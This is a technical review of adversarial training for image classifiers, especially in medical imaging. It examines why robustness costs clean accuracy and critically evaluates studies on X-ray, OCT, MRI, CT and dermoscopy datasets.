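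Schmidt and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a shortage of training data. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

This explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) constructs a task that has a perfectly accurate and robust solution, but on which adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy when data are limited. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows how this can happen in a linear model.

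Adversarial examples can make a network less accurate on unaltered images, even when the examples are labelled correctly, if it has too few images to determine the rest of its weights. Suppose a model has two weights whose true values are 1 and 0, and the original training data don't constrain either. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0, which happens to be right for the second. If we add a correct training example that requires the weights to sum to 1, the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second away from it. The model's predictions become worse overall if the variance of the second input is more than three times that of the first.

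### How to tell the two explanations apart

Training on more images should help to distinguish the two explanations. If the loss of accuracy comes from giving up useful nonrobust features that have no robust substitutes, it will remain however many images the network trains on. If it comes from a shortage of data, it should shrink towards zero as the training set grows.

Results so far differ on how the size of the training set affects the loss of clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, the clean accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it once there were enough. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so neither result shows what would happen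 with millions.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle. They measured how close images of different classes are in four datasets. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 grey levels in some pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels (8/255) can't close that gap, so a classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class could be both accurate and robust.

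However, data from the simple task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass this test too, even though accuracy and robustness conflict in that task. Two examples there typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, while the attacker can close a gap of only 0.12. Wide gaps between the images in a dataset therefore don't show that a network could learn a robust rule that works on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy beyond the images they measured. Their better evidence for a data shortage is that adversarially trained networks did much worse on test images than on training images.

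Both explanations may be partly right. A network might rely on nonrobust features because it was trained on too few images to learn subtler robust ones. More data would then gradually make the nonrobust features unnecessary. It would be useful to train on increasingly large subsets of a big medical collection, such as the public OCT scans, and track how much accuracy on unaltered images is lost at a fixed perturbation budget.

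### Nonrobust features in five medical datasets

Mouton and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. The tasks cover tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal OCT (OctMNIST), organs on CT slices (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). All images were 32 by 32 pixels, and every network was a 16-layer wide residual network trained from random weights.

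For each task, the researchers first trained a standard network. They then took the training images it classified correctly, altered each one with 100 steps of PGD (ε = 4/255) to push the network's prediction towards a randomly chosen class, and labelled the image with that class. They trained a new network on these altered images and tested it on the original test images.

The network that relied on patterns a radiologist would not recognise scored well above chance on all five tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. The adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features (patterns that survive an attack), scored only two points higher on unaltered X-rays, at 83.68%. The unrecognisable patterns were therefore almost as good as the robust ones for detecting pneumonia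 in this test set.

The method description leaves it unclear whether, in two-class tasks, the random class could be the same as the true one. If it could not, every pneumonia image was labelled "normal" and every normal image "pneumonia", so robust features would have pointed to the wrong class every time. If it could, about half the labels were correct, and robust features would have been uninformative. In either case, the network could not have reached 81.62% by using robust features.

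To measure the value of robust features, Mouton and colleagues trained further networks with TRADES, at β = 5 and with the same budget of 4/255. Clean balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points compared with standard training. It fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OCT. Under AutoAttack, again at 4/255, the standard networks got practically every image wrong, while the adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74%:

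| Dataset | Images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal OCT | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

*Balanced accuracy of the adversarially trained networks of Mouton and colleagues.*

These results are stronger evidence of robustness than those of Rodriguez and colleagues because AutoAttack is a harder test than one targeted PGD attack. But standard AutoAttack must be modified for two-class tasks, and Mouton and colleagues don't explain how they modified it for X-rays and ultrasound. If they left out the parts that fail, the true robust accuracy on those two tasks could be lower than reported.

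The results for the standard networks also contain a small inconsistency. Mouton and colleagues state that none had an adversarial accuracy above 0.04%, but also that one of them classified a single ultrasound image correctly. For one image to add only 0.04 percentage points to balanced accuracy on a two-class task, its class would need about 1,250 test images, and the ultrasound dataset, BreastMNIST, has far fewer. The correct figure is probably nearer 1%, which doesn't change the comparison.

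The low resolution matters more. Reducing an OCT scan from 496 by 512 pixels to 32 by 32 merges about 250 original pixels into each new one, so small drusen can disappear. Low resolution also weakens the attack. In the linear model from the worked example, the effect of an attack grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so a budget of 4/255 at 32 by 32 is about as powerful as 0.6/255 at 224 by 224. The accuracy losses and the robust accuracies could both be quite different at the resolution a hospital would use.

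The experiment also can't distinguish between the two explanations for the loss, because each task had only one training set size. The largest loss was on tissue slides, although X-rays and ultrasound had much smaller training sets. If a shortage of images were the only cause, the losses on X-rays and ultrasound should have been larger, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

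### What the robust networks gained on corrupted images

A feature that an adversarial perturbation can reverse might still survive ordinary blur or noise. Mouton and colleagues tested this with MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with blur, noise, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions. They averaged the results over all corruptions.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
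|---|---|---|---|
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |

*Balanced accuracy with and without corruptions in the experiments of Mouton and colleagues.*

On corrupted OCT scans, the standard network scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and adversarial training raised accuracy by 33 points. On corrupted tissue slides, the gain was 21 points, but the adversarially trained network still got more than half of the images wrong.

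Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often images are corrupted. On OCT, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 10.3 points on unaltered images and raises it by 33.2 points on corrupted ones, so the loss and gain cancel out when 10.3 / (10.3 + 33.2), or 24%, of the images are corrupted. On tissue slides, they cancel out at 37%. These percentages apply only to corruptions as severe as those in the test set, so a clinic where most scans are slightly blurred could get a quite different result.

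Chest X-rays were the exception, because adversarial training did not give the best result on corrupted X-rays. The network trained only on nonrobust features did well on them, since the patterns it had learned withstood ordinary corruptions even though they were easy for an attacker to reverse. A hospital therefore can't infer a classifier's weakness against attacks from its weakness against poor image quality, or vice versa. For the X-ray task, this experiment gives no reason to accept lower accuracy on clean images to handle poor ones better.

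Mouton and colleagues point out several limits. They tested artificial corruptions rather than images from another hospital or scanner, and used only one architecture, a convolutional network. They also did not train any network on blurred or noisy images, which might have achieved some of the same gain. Such ordinary augmentation takes much less computation because it needs no attack at each training step, and it may reduce clean accuracy less. Without that comparison, the results show that adversarial training can help with corrupted images, but not that it is a good way to do so. The average over all corruptions also hides which ones improved. Faint noise, unlike a large change in contrast, resembles the changes used in adversarial training.

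### Why robust networks have more readable gradients

In the simple task studied by Tsipras and colleagues, a standard classifier's gradient with respect to its input is spread over 10,000 weak features and would look like noise, while the robust classifier's gradient contains only the reliable feature. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two normally distributed classes, adversarial training in the worst case brings the gradient closer to the direction from the average image of one class to that of the other.

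Real networks behave similarly. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible structures. When they attacked these networks with a very large budget, the altered images often looked like another class, whereas the same attack on a standard network produced what looked like noise. This is also evidence against gradient masking, since misleading gradients would be unlikely to produce a recognisable image. In an example from Mouton and colleagues, a robust network's saliency map stayed on the kidney in a CT slice after an attack, while the standard network's map changed completely. This example does not show whether radiologists find such maps more useful.

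Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, used these gradients to create counterfactual retinal images, which show how a particular patient's eye might look with or without a disease. They generated the images with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. At each step, a classifier's gradient pushed the image towards the chosen diagnosis, while a penalty kept it close to the original.

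When researchers used a standard classifier's gradient to alter healthy fundus photographs and raise their disease score, the images hardly changed, because the score could rise without visible lesions. Using the gradient of a classifier trained with TRADES added clear haemorrhages and other signs of diabetic retinopathy. This classifier was less accurate, however, so the researchers combined the two by adjusting the robust gradient to stay within a fixed angle of the standard one.

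| Classifier | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fundus, two classes | 92.39% (80.67%) | 90.03% (74.35%) |
| OCT, four classes | 96.35% (95.87%) | 95.03% (93.29%) |

*Clean accuracy, with balanced accuracy in brackets, in the experiments of Ilanchezian and colleagues.*

The OCT loss of under 3 points is much smaller than the 10 points in Mouton and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments also used different perturbation budgets. The OCT experiment limited the L2 norm to 0.5, which is about half a grey level per pixel if spread evenly over a 256 by 256 greyscale image. The fundus comparison is harder to interpret. The robust classifier scored 90.03%, but always answering "normal" would have scored 89.5% on the same test images. The two fundus classifiers also started from different pretrained weights, which may account for part of the gap in their accuracy.

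Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three. For fundus photographs, they succeeded 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When the images came from an older method that used classifier gradients without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists spotted them 90% of the time. In another test, five ophthalmologists graded real photographs correctly 81% of the time and generated ones 78% of the time. That comparison favours the method somewhat, because it included only generated images that more than five experts had already taken for real. The experts also saw only images made with the combined gradients, so their ratings don't show how much the robust classifier contributed.

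The OCT images were less realistic. Ophthalmologists identified them more often than chance in all four classes, and picked out the ones meant to look healthy 67% of the time. The method replaced the fluid-filled cavities of a diseased retina with plausible texture, but often failed to restore the normal thickness of its layers.

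## Can the loss of accuracy be avoided?

Several methods reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered medical images, and a few studies have measured no loss. But none of the studies discussed here shows that a single classifier can be as accurate as a standard one on these images and also robust under a strong attack. Some studies compared the robust network with a weak standard one, or tested too few images to detect a loss. In the best-known case, the network contains two classifiers, one accurate and one robust, and a hospital would have to choose between them.

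### Mixing clean images into the batch

The simplest remedy is to train on unaltered and attacked images together. Rao, Cao and colleagues tried this in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), training a DenseNet-121 to predict six labels on CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays. After six epochs (passes through the data) of standard training, they weighted the loss 60% on unaltered X-rays and 40% on X-rays attacked with 10-step PGD at 4/255. The network's average AUC was 0.876 on unaltered X-rays, almost the same as the standard network's 0.878, and 0.807 under white-box PGD.

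The AUC still fell sharply as the perturbation budget grew, so Rao and colleagues added a filter that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. Beyond a budget of about 8/255, the combination had a higher AUC than adversarial training alone. However, they attacked the adversarially trained network directly, whereas they tested the combination on images computed against the undefended network. This favours the combination and gives little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about the filter. The filter also reduced the standard network's AUC on unaltered X-rays to 0.703.

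Even the result at 4/255 may overstate the network's robustness. A single-step FGSM attack on the mixed-batch network reduced its AUC to 0.858, but FGSM images computed on a separate ResNet-50 reduced it further, to 0.840. This suggests gradient masking, unless the transferred images had a larger perturbation budget. With multi-step attacks, the transferred images were not more damaging than those computed on the network itself.

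Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that training on a mix of unaltered and attacked images can produce robustness that disappears under a longer attack. They trained 152-layer residual networks on ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255 and tested them with 2,000 steps of PGD. Accuracy under this attack was 20.9% for a network trained on an equal mix and 39.2% for one trained only on attacked images. When they shortened the training attack from 30 steps to 10, accuracy fell to about 3% for the mixed-batch network but only to about 37% for the other.

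A test with few attack steps can miss this weakness. One network was trained on 10-step attacks, using a variant of mixed training that also rewards similar outputs for the two versions of each image. It scored 47% under 10 steps of PGD and 3% under 2,000. Rao and colleagues also trained on 10-step attacks, and they don't report testing the mixed-batch network with anywhere near 2,000 steps.

Their network may still be robust at 4/255, because Xie and Yuille found that mixed batches worked well at a smaller budget, such as 8/255. A smaller budget makes attacked images more like unaltered ones, so one network can handle both more easily. Most budgets in medical imaging are below 8/255.

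### Two sets of normalisation layers

Xie and Yuille traced the problem with mixed batches to batch normalisation, because attacked images produced features with larger averages and spreads than unaltered ones. They gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers but kept the filters shared. They also tried group normalisation, which computes these statistics separately for each image and so needs only one set of layers.

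| Training images and normalisation | Clean accuracy | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only, batch normalisation | 78.9% | – |
| Attacked only, batch normalisation | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both, separate batch normalisation, clean layers in use | 79.3% | – |
| Both, separate batch normalisation, attack layers in use | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both, group normalisation | 67.5% | 39.0% |

*ImageNet results of Xie and Yuille at a budget of 16/255. Dashes mark combinations that their comparison leaves out.*

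With separate layers, the network reached 79.3% clean accuracy when it used the clean layers, which made it as accurate as a standard network. It reached 38.3% robust accuracy only when it used the attack layers, and it was then about 15 points less accurate on unaltered photographs. Group normalisation produced a smaller but more useful improvement, because a single classifier gained 5 points of clean accuracy over training on attacked images alone and kept almost the same robustness, although it was still 11 points less accurate than the standard network.

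A small example shows how the same filters can give two different classifiers. Batch normalisation turns a feature value h into

g · (h − m) / s + c

where m and s are the stored average and standard deviation, and g and c are the learned scale and shift. Suppose that the clean layers have m = 1, s = 1 and g = 1, the attack layers have m = 1.5, s = 2 and g = 0.5, and c is 0 in both. A feature value of 3 then becomes 2 with the clean layers and 0.375 with the attack layers. If an attack raises the feature by 1, the output rises by 1 with the clean layers but by only 0.25 with the attack layers. Over many layers, such differences can decide whether an attack succeeds.

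These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In a small network with one hidden layer, Han and colleagues found that the learned scale g of the attack layers shrank as the training attack got stronger, but the scale of the clean layers did not change.

### Equal accuracy on X-rays, MRI and CT?

Han and colleagues brought separate normalisation to medical images and concluded that, with enough data, an adversarially trained network can be as accurate as a standard one. They trained ResNet-50 networks on three datasets:

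- 191,027 frontal chest X-rays from CheXpert
- 3,081 slices from 917 knee MRI scans, graded for injury to the anterior cruciate ligament
- 6,691 patches from 888 lung CT scans, labelled for malignancy

Three networks were compared on each dataset: a standard one, an adversarially trained one with a single set of normalisation layers, and an adversarially trained one with two sets. The network with a single set was clearly less accurate than the standard one on the MRI and CT images, but the gap was smaller on the much larger X-ray set. The network with two sets was about as accurate as the standard one on all three datasets. On lung CT, its AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.952 for the standard network. On the three grades of knee injury, the two networks differed by at most 0.003.

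The benefit may not come from the normalisation layers alone. The formula for the network with one set of these layers includes only attacked images, but according to a figure caption, it was trained on both attacked and unaltered images. If the formula is correct, the network with two sets also had the advantage of training on unaltered images.

The X-ray results varied much more between findings:

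| Finding | Standard training | Adversarial training, two sets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.798 | 0.853 | +0.055 |
| Oedema | 0.937 | 0.927 | −0.010 |
| Consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 | +0.018 |
| Pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 | −0.063 |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.808 | 0.818 | +0.010 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 | −0.074 |
| Effusion | 0.912 | 0.931 | +0.019 |

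*AUC on unaltered CheXpert images in the experiments of Han and colleagues.*

The average over the seven findings fell only from 0.871 to 0.864. Han and colleagues report that none of the differences was statistically significant, but they could hardly have detected one with 202 test X-rays and a threshold of p < 0.001. The two networks detected 71.4% and 56.9% of the pneumothoraces, which is close to 5/7 and 4/7, so the test set probably contained only about seven, and the whole difference in detection rate could come from one patient.

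Their p-values show that the test was insensitive. For pneumothorax, the difference of 0.074 was only about 0.44 standard errors (one-sided p = 0.33). Significance at p < 0.001 requires about 3.1 standard errors, so the difference would have had to be around 0.52, seven times as large. The adversarially trained network could have ranked patients worse than chance and the loss still would not have been significant.

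The X-ray test can neither show a loss for pneumothorax nor rule out a large one, because only seven of the 202 X-rays were pneumothorax cases. The printed confidence intervals (0.836 to 0.895 and 0.748 to 0.834) don't overlap, which suggests a loss, but they are much too narrow. With so few cases, a standard approximation gives an AUC of 0.865 a margin of about ±0.17, not ±0.03.

The MRI and CT comparisons have a different weakness. Han and colleagues split individual slices and patches at random, not by patient. If each knee scan contributes three slices, a test slice has a 96% chance of coming from the same knee as at least one training slice. This overlap could hide a real difference between the networks.

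### More data, and another hospital's X-rays

To test whether more data helps, Han and colleagues also trained on random samples of 1% (1,910) and 10% (19,103) of the CheXpert X-rays. For most findings, the AUC of the network with two sets of normalisation layers rose with more data. For cardiomegaly, oedema and pneumothorax, the network with a single set did about as well when trained on 10% of the data as on all of it. More data alone therefore didn't prevent the loss of accuracy for these three findings, at least with this architecture and these settings. All these results come from the same 202 test X-rays, so the curves for the rarer findings are unreliable.

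Pneumonia was the exception. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable on it than the standard one. Han and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of cases, since only 2.4% of CheXpert is positive for pneumonia. But they also counted uncertain labels as positive in training, and their table lists 20,656 pneumonia images, slightly more than for pneumothorax and many more than the 12,983 for consolidation, on which the network did well. Judging by these counts, about three quarters of the pneumonia labels appear to have been uncertain. Poor labels may therefore explain the result better than a lack of images, though it is unclear why they would harm adversarial training more than standard training.

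The external test is more informative. Han and colleagues tested the CheXpert networks, without further training, on 22,433 X-rays of 6,187 patients from ChestX-ray8, an earlier release of ChestX-ray14. The sample probably contained about 290 pneumonias and 1,060 pneumothoraces, based on the totals for the full dataset. The network with two sets of normalisation layers did better than the one with a single set and came close to the standard network, but it was slightly less accurate on cardiomegaly, oedema and atelectasis.

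Cardiomegaly had shown the largest gain on the 202 internal X-rays, so that gain was either due to chance or specific to CheXpert. Han and colleagues suggest that the two collections differ in pixel intensity and that robust networks need more data to generalise. Their results support a small loss of accuracy on images from another hospital better than they support exactly equal accuracy.

### Which classifier would a hospital use?

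Han and colleagues' network also contains two classifiers, one using the clean layers and one using the attack layers, and they can give different diagnoses for the same X-ray. Han and colleagues presumably measured the high clean AUC with the clean layers, because they credit those layers with preserving accuracy. They show that the network resists attacks, but they don't report an attack on the classifier that uses the clean layers. They would need that test to support the claim that the network is both robust and accurate.

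The accurate classifier is probably easier to attack, because its normalisation layers train only on unaltered images and nothing in the loss directly penalises their sensitivity to an attack. When Han and colleagues plotted how the loss changes around an X-ray, the surface was smooth with the attack layers and changed dramatically when they switched to the clean ones. They see the less smooth loss as a benefit, because too much smoothing removes useful detail, but it also gives an attacker more to exploit. The shared filters did train on attacked images, so the accurate classifier may still be more robust than a standard network.

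The budget experiment supports the same conclusion. Increasing the training budget from 0.005 to 0.04, or from about 1.3/255 to 10/255, hardly changed the network's performance on clean images. With a single classifier, a larger budget usually reduces accuracy more, as Tsipras and colleagues found on photographs. The stable performance here suggests that the constraint that makes the other classifier robust has little effect on the clean layers.

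A hospital that receives an X-ray doesn't know whether someone has altered it, so it can't simply choose the right layers for each image. It has four options:

1. *Always use the clean layers.* Clean accuracy stays high, but robustness is unknown.
2. *Always use the attack layers.* The network is robust, but the loss of clean accuracy probably returns, as it did on ImageNet.
3. *Let a detector choose.* An attacker can then look for a change that fools both the detector and the accurate classifier.
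4. *Run both, and send disagreements to a doctor.* An attacker would have to fool the robust classifier as well to cause an undetected error, but some unaltered images would also need a review.

The fourth option replaces the loss of accuracy with extra work. In Xie and Yuille's experiment, the two classifiers had clean accuracies of 79.3% and 64.4%, so they must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of unaltered photographs. The disagreement rate on X-rays could be much lower. Han and colleagues could resolve most of this uncertainty by attacking the clean layers with white-box PGD and reporting the attack layers' AUC on unaltered images.

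### What radiologists thought of the saliency maps

An adversarially trained network that is less accurate than a standard one could still be useful if its saliency maps help doctors check its answers. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate maps for 100 images from each dataset on a scale from 0, if the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, to 5, if they pointed to it unambiguously.

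| Images | Standard training | Adversarial training, one set | Adversarial training, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

*Average ratings of saliency maps by six radiologists, out of 5.*

The improvement over standard training was large, but even the best maps were mediocre. On the rating scale, 2 means a doubtful, moderate correlation with the disease and 3 means a definite but partial one. On X-rays and CT, most of the improvement came from adversarial training itself, while on knee MRI it came mainly from the second set of normalisation layers.

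The radiologists' ratings varied considerably. Their average ratings for the X-ray maps of the network with two sets ranged from 2.12 to 3.30, and one radiologist rated the X-ray maps almost the same with one set as with two (2.49 and 2.52). Another preferred the standard network's MRI maps to those of the network with one set, although the preprint describes the ranking as consistent across all readers. All six radiologists were co-authors of the study. They rated the maps independently, but they could probably recognize the standard network's maps, which look like noise.

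Han and colleagues also tested whether adding random noise to the training images would have the same effect, but it did not match adversarial training. One radiologist rated the resulting X-ray maps 1.14 for weak noise and 1.35 for strong noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. It is unclear how much the noise helped without the same radiologist's rating of the standard maps, because the six readers' average ratings of those maps ranged from 0.13 to 1.53.

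These results don't show whether the maps improve diagnosis, and Han and colleagues call that an open question. They also don't state which layers produced the rated maps. If the hospital used the clean layers for its diagnoses, only maps from those layers would explain them.

### Changing the loss

Other remedies keep a single classifier and change what its training rewards. Dong and colleagues compared five versions of adversarial training on the same data. Besides ordinary PGD training and TRADES, they included three variants:

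- MART gives more weight to images that the network already gets wrong.
- MPAdvT, designed for medical images, trains on perturbations of several strengths.
- HAT adds helper images with larger perturbations, labelled by a standard network, to stop the decision boundary from moving further than it needs to.

The dermoscopy results below come from a ResNet-18 that sorted lesions into three classes. The training budget was 8/255.

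| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 8.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 52.0% | 47.9% | 35.5% | 20.9% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 49.1% | 31.6% | 12.7% |
| MART | 49.6% | 45.5% | 30.3% | 14.0% |
| MPAdvT | 52.8% | 49.1% | 36.2% | 22.5% |
| HAT | 57.1% | 50.7% | 32.8% | 12.5% |

*Accuracy on three-class dermoscopy in the experiments of Dong and colleagues.*

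On this network, HAT recovered 5 of the 8 points of clean accuracy that PGD training had lost. It was also the most robust method against small changes (1/255), but it was 8 points worse than PGD training against large ones (8/255). HAT could therefore suit a hospital that cares mainly about small changes. MPAdvT did slightly better than PGD training in every column, but the differences of 1 to 2 points are well within sampling error for a test set of about 750 images.

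The ranking also depends on the network. On the two other architectures that Dong and colleagues tried, HAT lost the least clean accuracy and was the most robust at 8/255. It still lost about 4 points on dermoscopy compared with standard training.

HAT didn't lose any accuracy in one comparison, where the ResNet-18 sorted the lesions into only two classes. Its clean accuracy was 68.6% with HAT and 64.9% with standard training. But 64.9% is poor for a two-class task, so this result doesn't show that a good classifier could avoid the loss. The 3.7-point difference is also only slightly larger than either figure's margin of error.

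High robustness in such a comparison can also indicate a poor classifier. On two-class fundus photographs, MART had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (49.2%), but its clean accuracy was only 55.0%, compared with 71.3% for standard training. A network that gave the same answer for nearly every photograph could produce similar figures.

### When adversarial training raised the clean AUC

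Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve performance on unaltered chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-18 on 8,000 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and measured its AUC over 14 diseases.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.517 | 0.304 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.531 | 0.355 |

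*AUC on chest X-rays in the experiments of Dong and colleagues.*

Adversarial training at 4/255 raised the clean AUC by 0.026. Dong and colleagues think that small perturbations act as extra training images, which help because X-rays have similar anatomy and backgrounds. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy on photographs when there were few training images. But in Han and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with a single set of normalisation layers did worst on the smaller datasets, so a small training set doesn't guarantee this benefit.

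The gain may also be due more to a weak standard network than to adversarial training. The experiment used about 7% of the available X-rays, and the only augmentation was random flipping. More flexible augmentation or more X-rays might have raised the standard network's AUC by more than 0.026. The test set of 2,000 X-rays was also small for rare diseases. At the rate in the full collection, it would contain only about 26 X-rays showing pneumonia.

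Robustness was also limited. When the attack matched the training budget of 4/255, the AUC was 0.517, barely better than chance. The attack reversed the standard network's ranking of sick and healthy patients. Adversarial training prevented this reversal, but the network could still barely tell the two groups apart. At 1/255, the AUC was 0.659, which is much more useful. These results are good evidence that protection against very small changes does not have to reduce the clean AUC of a network trained on few images.

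### A different budget for each image

A fixed budget may be too large for some training images and too small for others. If an image lies close to the decision boundary, a large perturbation can push it deep into the other class, and learning to classify it correctly can distort the boundary for unaltered images. Li and colleagues therefore adjust the budget to each image's vulnerability during training. They first attack every image in the batch with the same ε and measure how much its loss rises, ΔL. They then compare this rise with the batch average, ΔL_avg, and change the size of the perturbation by

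γ = ε · |ΔL − ΔL_avg| / ΔL_avg

The perturbation shrinks by γ if the image is more vulnerable than average and grows by γ if it is less vulnerable. Suppose ε is 0.3 in the L2 norm, the attack uses all of it, and the average rise in the loss is 2. An image whose loss rises by 3 gets a new budget of 0.15, and one whose loss rises by 1 gets 0.45. If the loss rises by more than twice the average, the formula gives a negative budget, so the code presumably stops at zero, which would leave the most vulnerable images with no attack.

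The method also adds a term that is meant to make the predictions for the original and attacked images agree. As printed, the term equals 0.69 when the two predictions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap at all, so minimising it would push them apart. This is probably a sign error in the text, like those in the formulas of Rodriguez and colleagues and Han and colleagues.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 20-step iterative FGSM |
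|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.8% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, fixed budget | 70.4% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Mixed batches, fixed budget | 71.7% | 60.2% | 45.9% |
| Adaptive budget | 71.9% | 65.5% | 54.0% |

*Average accuracy of three common networks on HAM10000 dermoscopy images in the experiments of Li and colleagues.*

The adaptive budget recovered only 1.5 of the 5.4 points of clean accuracy that PGD training had lost. It was just 0.3 points more accurate on unaltered images than mixed batches, but clearly more robust. Its robustness advantage over ordinary PGD training is less certain. It led by 2 points under PGD attack but tied under iterative FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step and lowered accuracy further. On three smaller networks, it led by almost 6 points under iterative FGSM, so the benefit may be real but uneven.

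### Combining adversarial training with augmentation

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, try to protect a classifier against attacks and natural changes in image quality at the same time. Their loss has two parts. The first is the cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second measures how much the predictions differ between the original image, an augmented copy and the attacked version, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

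JSD = ⅓ · [ KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) + KL(p₃ ‖ M) ]

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three predictions and M is their average. An earlier method, RobustAugMix, uses the same second part but computes the cross-entropy on the original image. It kept clean accuracy high but was less robust.

For example, suppose a network gives a diseased patient a 90% probability of disease on the original X-ray, 80% on the augmented copy and 30% on the attacked version. The divergence is 0.16, while the cross-entropy is 0.11 on the original and 1.20 on the attacked version. Unless the divergence has a large weight, a network trained with RobustAugMix would learn little from this patient, while one trained with the new method would learn mainly from the attacked version. This should make the network more robust, but it also moves training closer to ordinary adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy.

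Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared their method with six others on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, training five networks per method. They report that their method was the most robust to attacks and natural changes on every task while keeping high clean accuracy. That accuracy may still be lower than with standard training. They chose the X-ray and ultrasound attack budgets near the point where the standard network's accuracy begins to fall, so the attacks in training may have been fairly mild.

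Their test of natural changes altered the contrast of the test images in the same way as in training, which favours methods that use this augmentation. The result shows that the networks trained with it learned to handle altered contrast, but not that they would work on images from an unfamiliar scanner. The ultrasound test set may also contain near-copies of training images, because the 3,119 frames come from only 195 videos.

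## How much depends on the network architecture?

The choice of network can matter as much as adversarial training itself. In one experiment, two networks trained without adversarial training had almost the same accuracy on unaltered chest X-rays, but on attacked ones, one scored 88% and the other less than 1%. Researchers disagree about which networks resist attacks best. Most comparisons change several properties of the network at once, and architecture cannot explain some of the results of a 2025 benchmark.

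### The case for larger networks

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robust classifier needs a much larger network than a merely accurate one. A straight line may separate two groups of points in a plane but still cut through the squares of half-width ε around some of them. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend more, so a network needs more filters or layers to represent it.

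On handwritten digits, they started with a tiny convolutional network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. PGD training reached a lower loss on attacked images when the network was larger. Larger networks also resisted single-step attacks better after standard training, especially when the perturbations were small. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) reports that, among adversarially trained residual networks with 20 to 56 layers, the deeper ones were more robust on everyday photographs.

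The view that larger networks are more robust is also common in medical imaging. Dong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that robustness "correlates strongly with network capacity". Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, consider the type of design more important than size alone. Rodriguez and colleagues disagree with both and advise hospitals that can't defend a classifier to pick the smallest one that is accurate enough.

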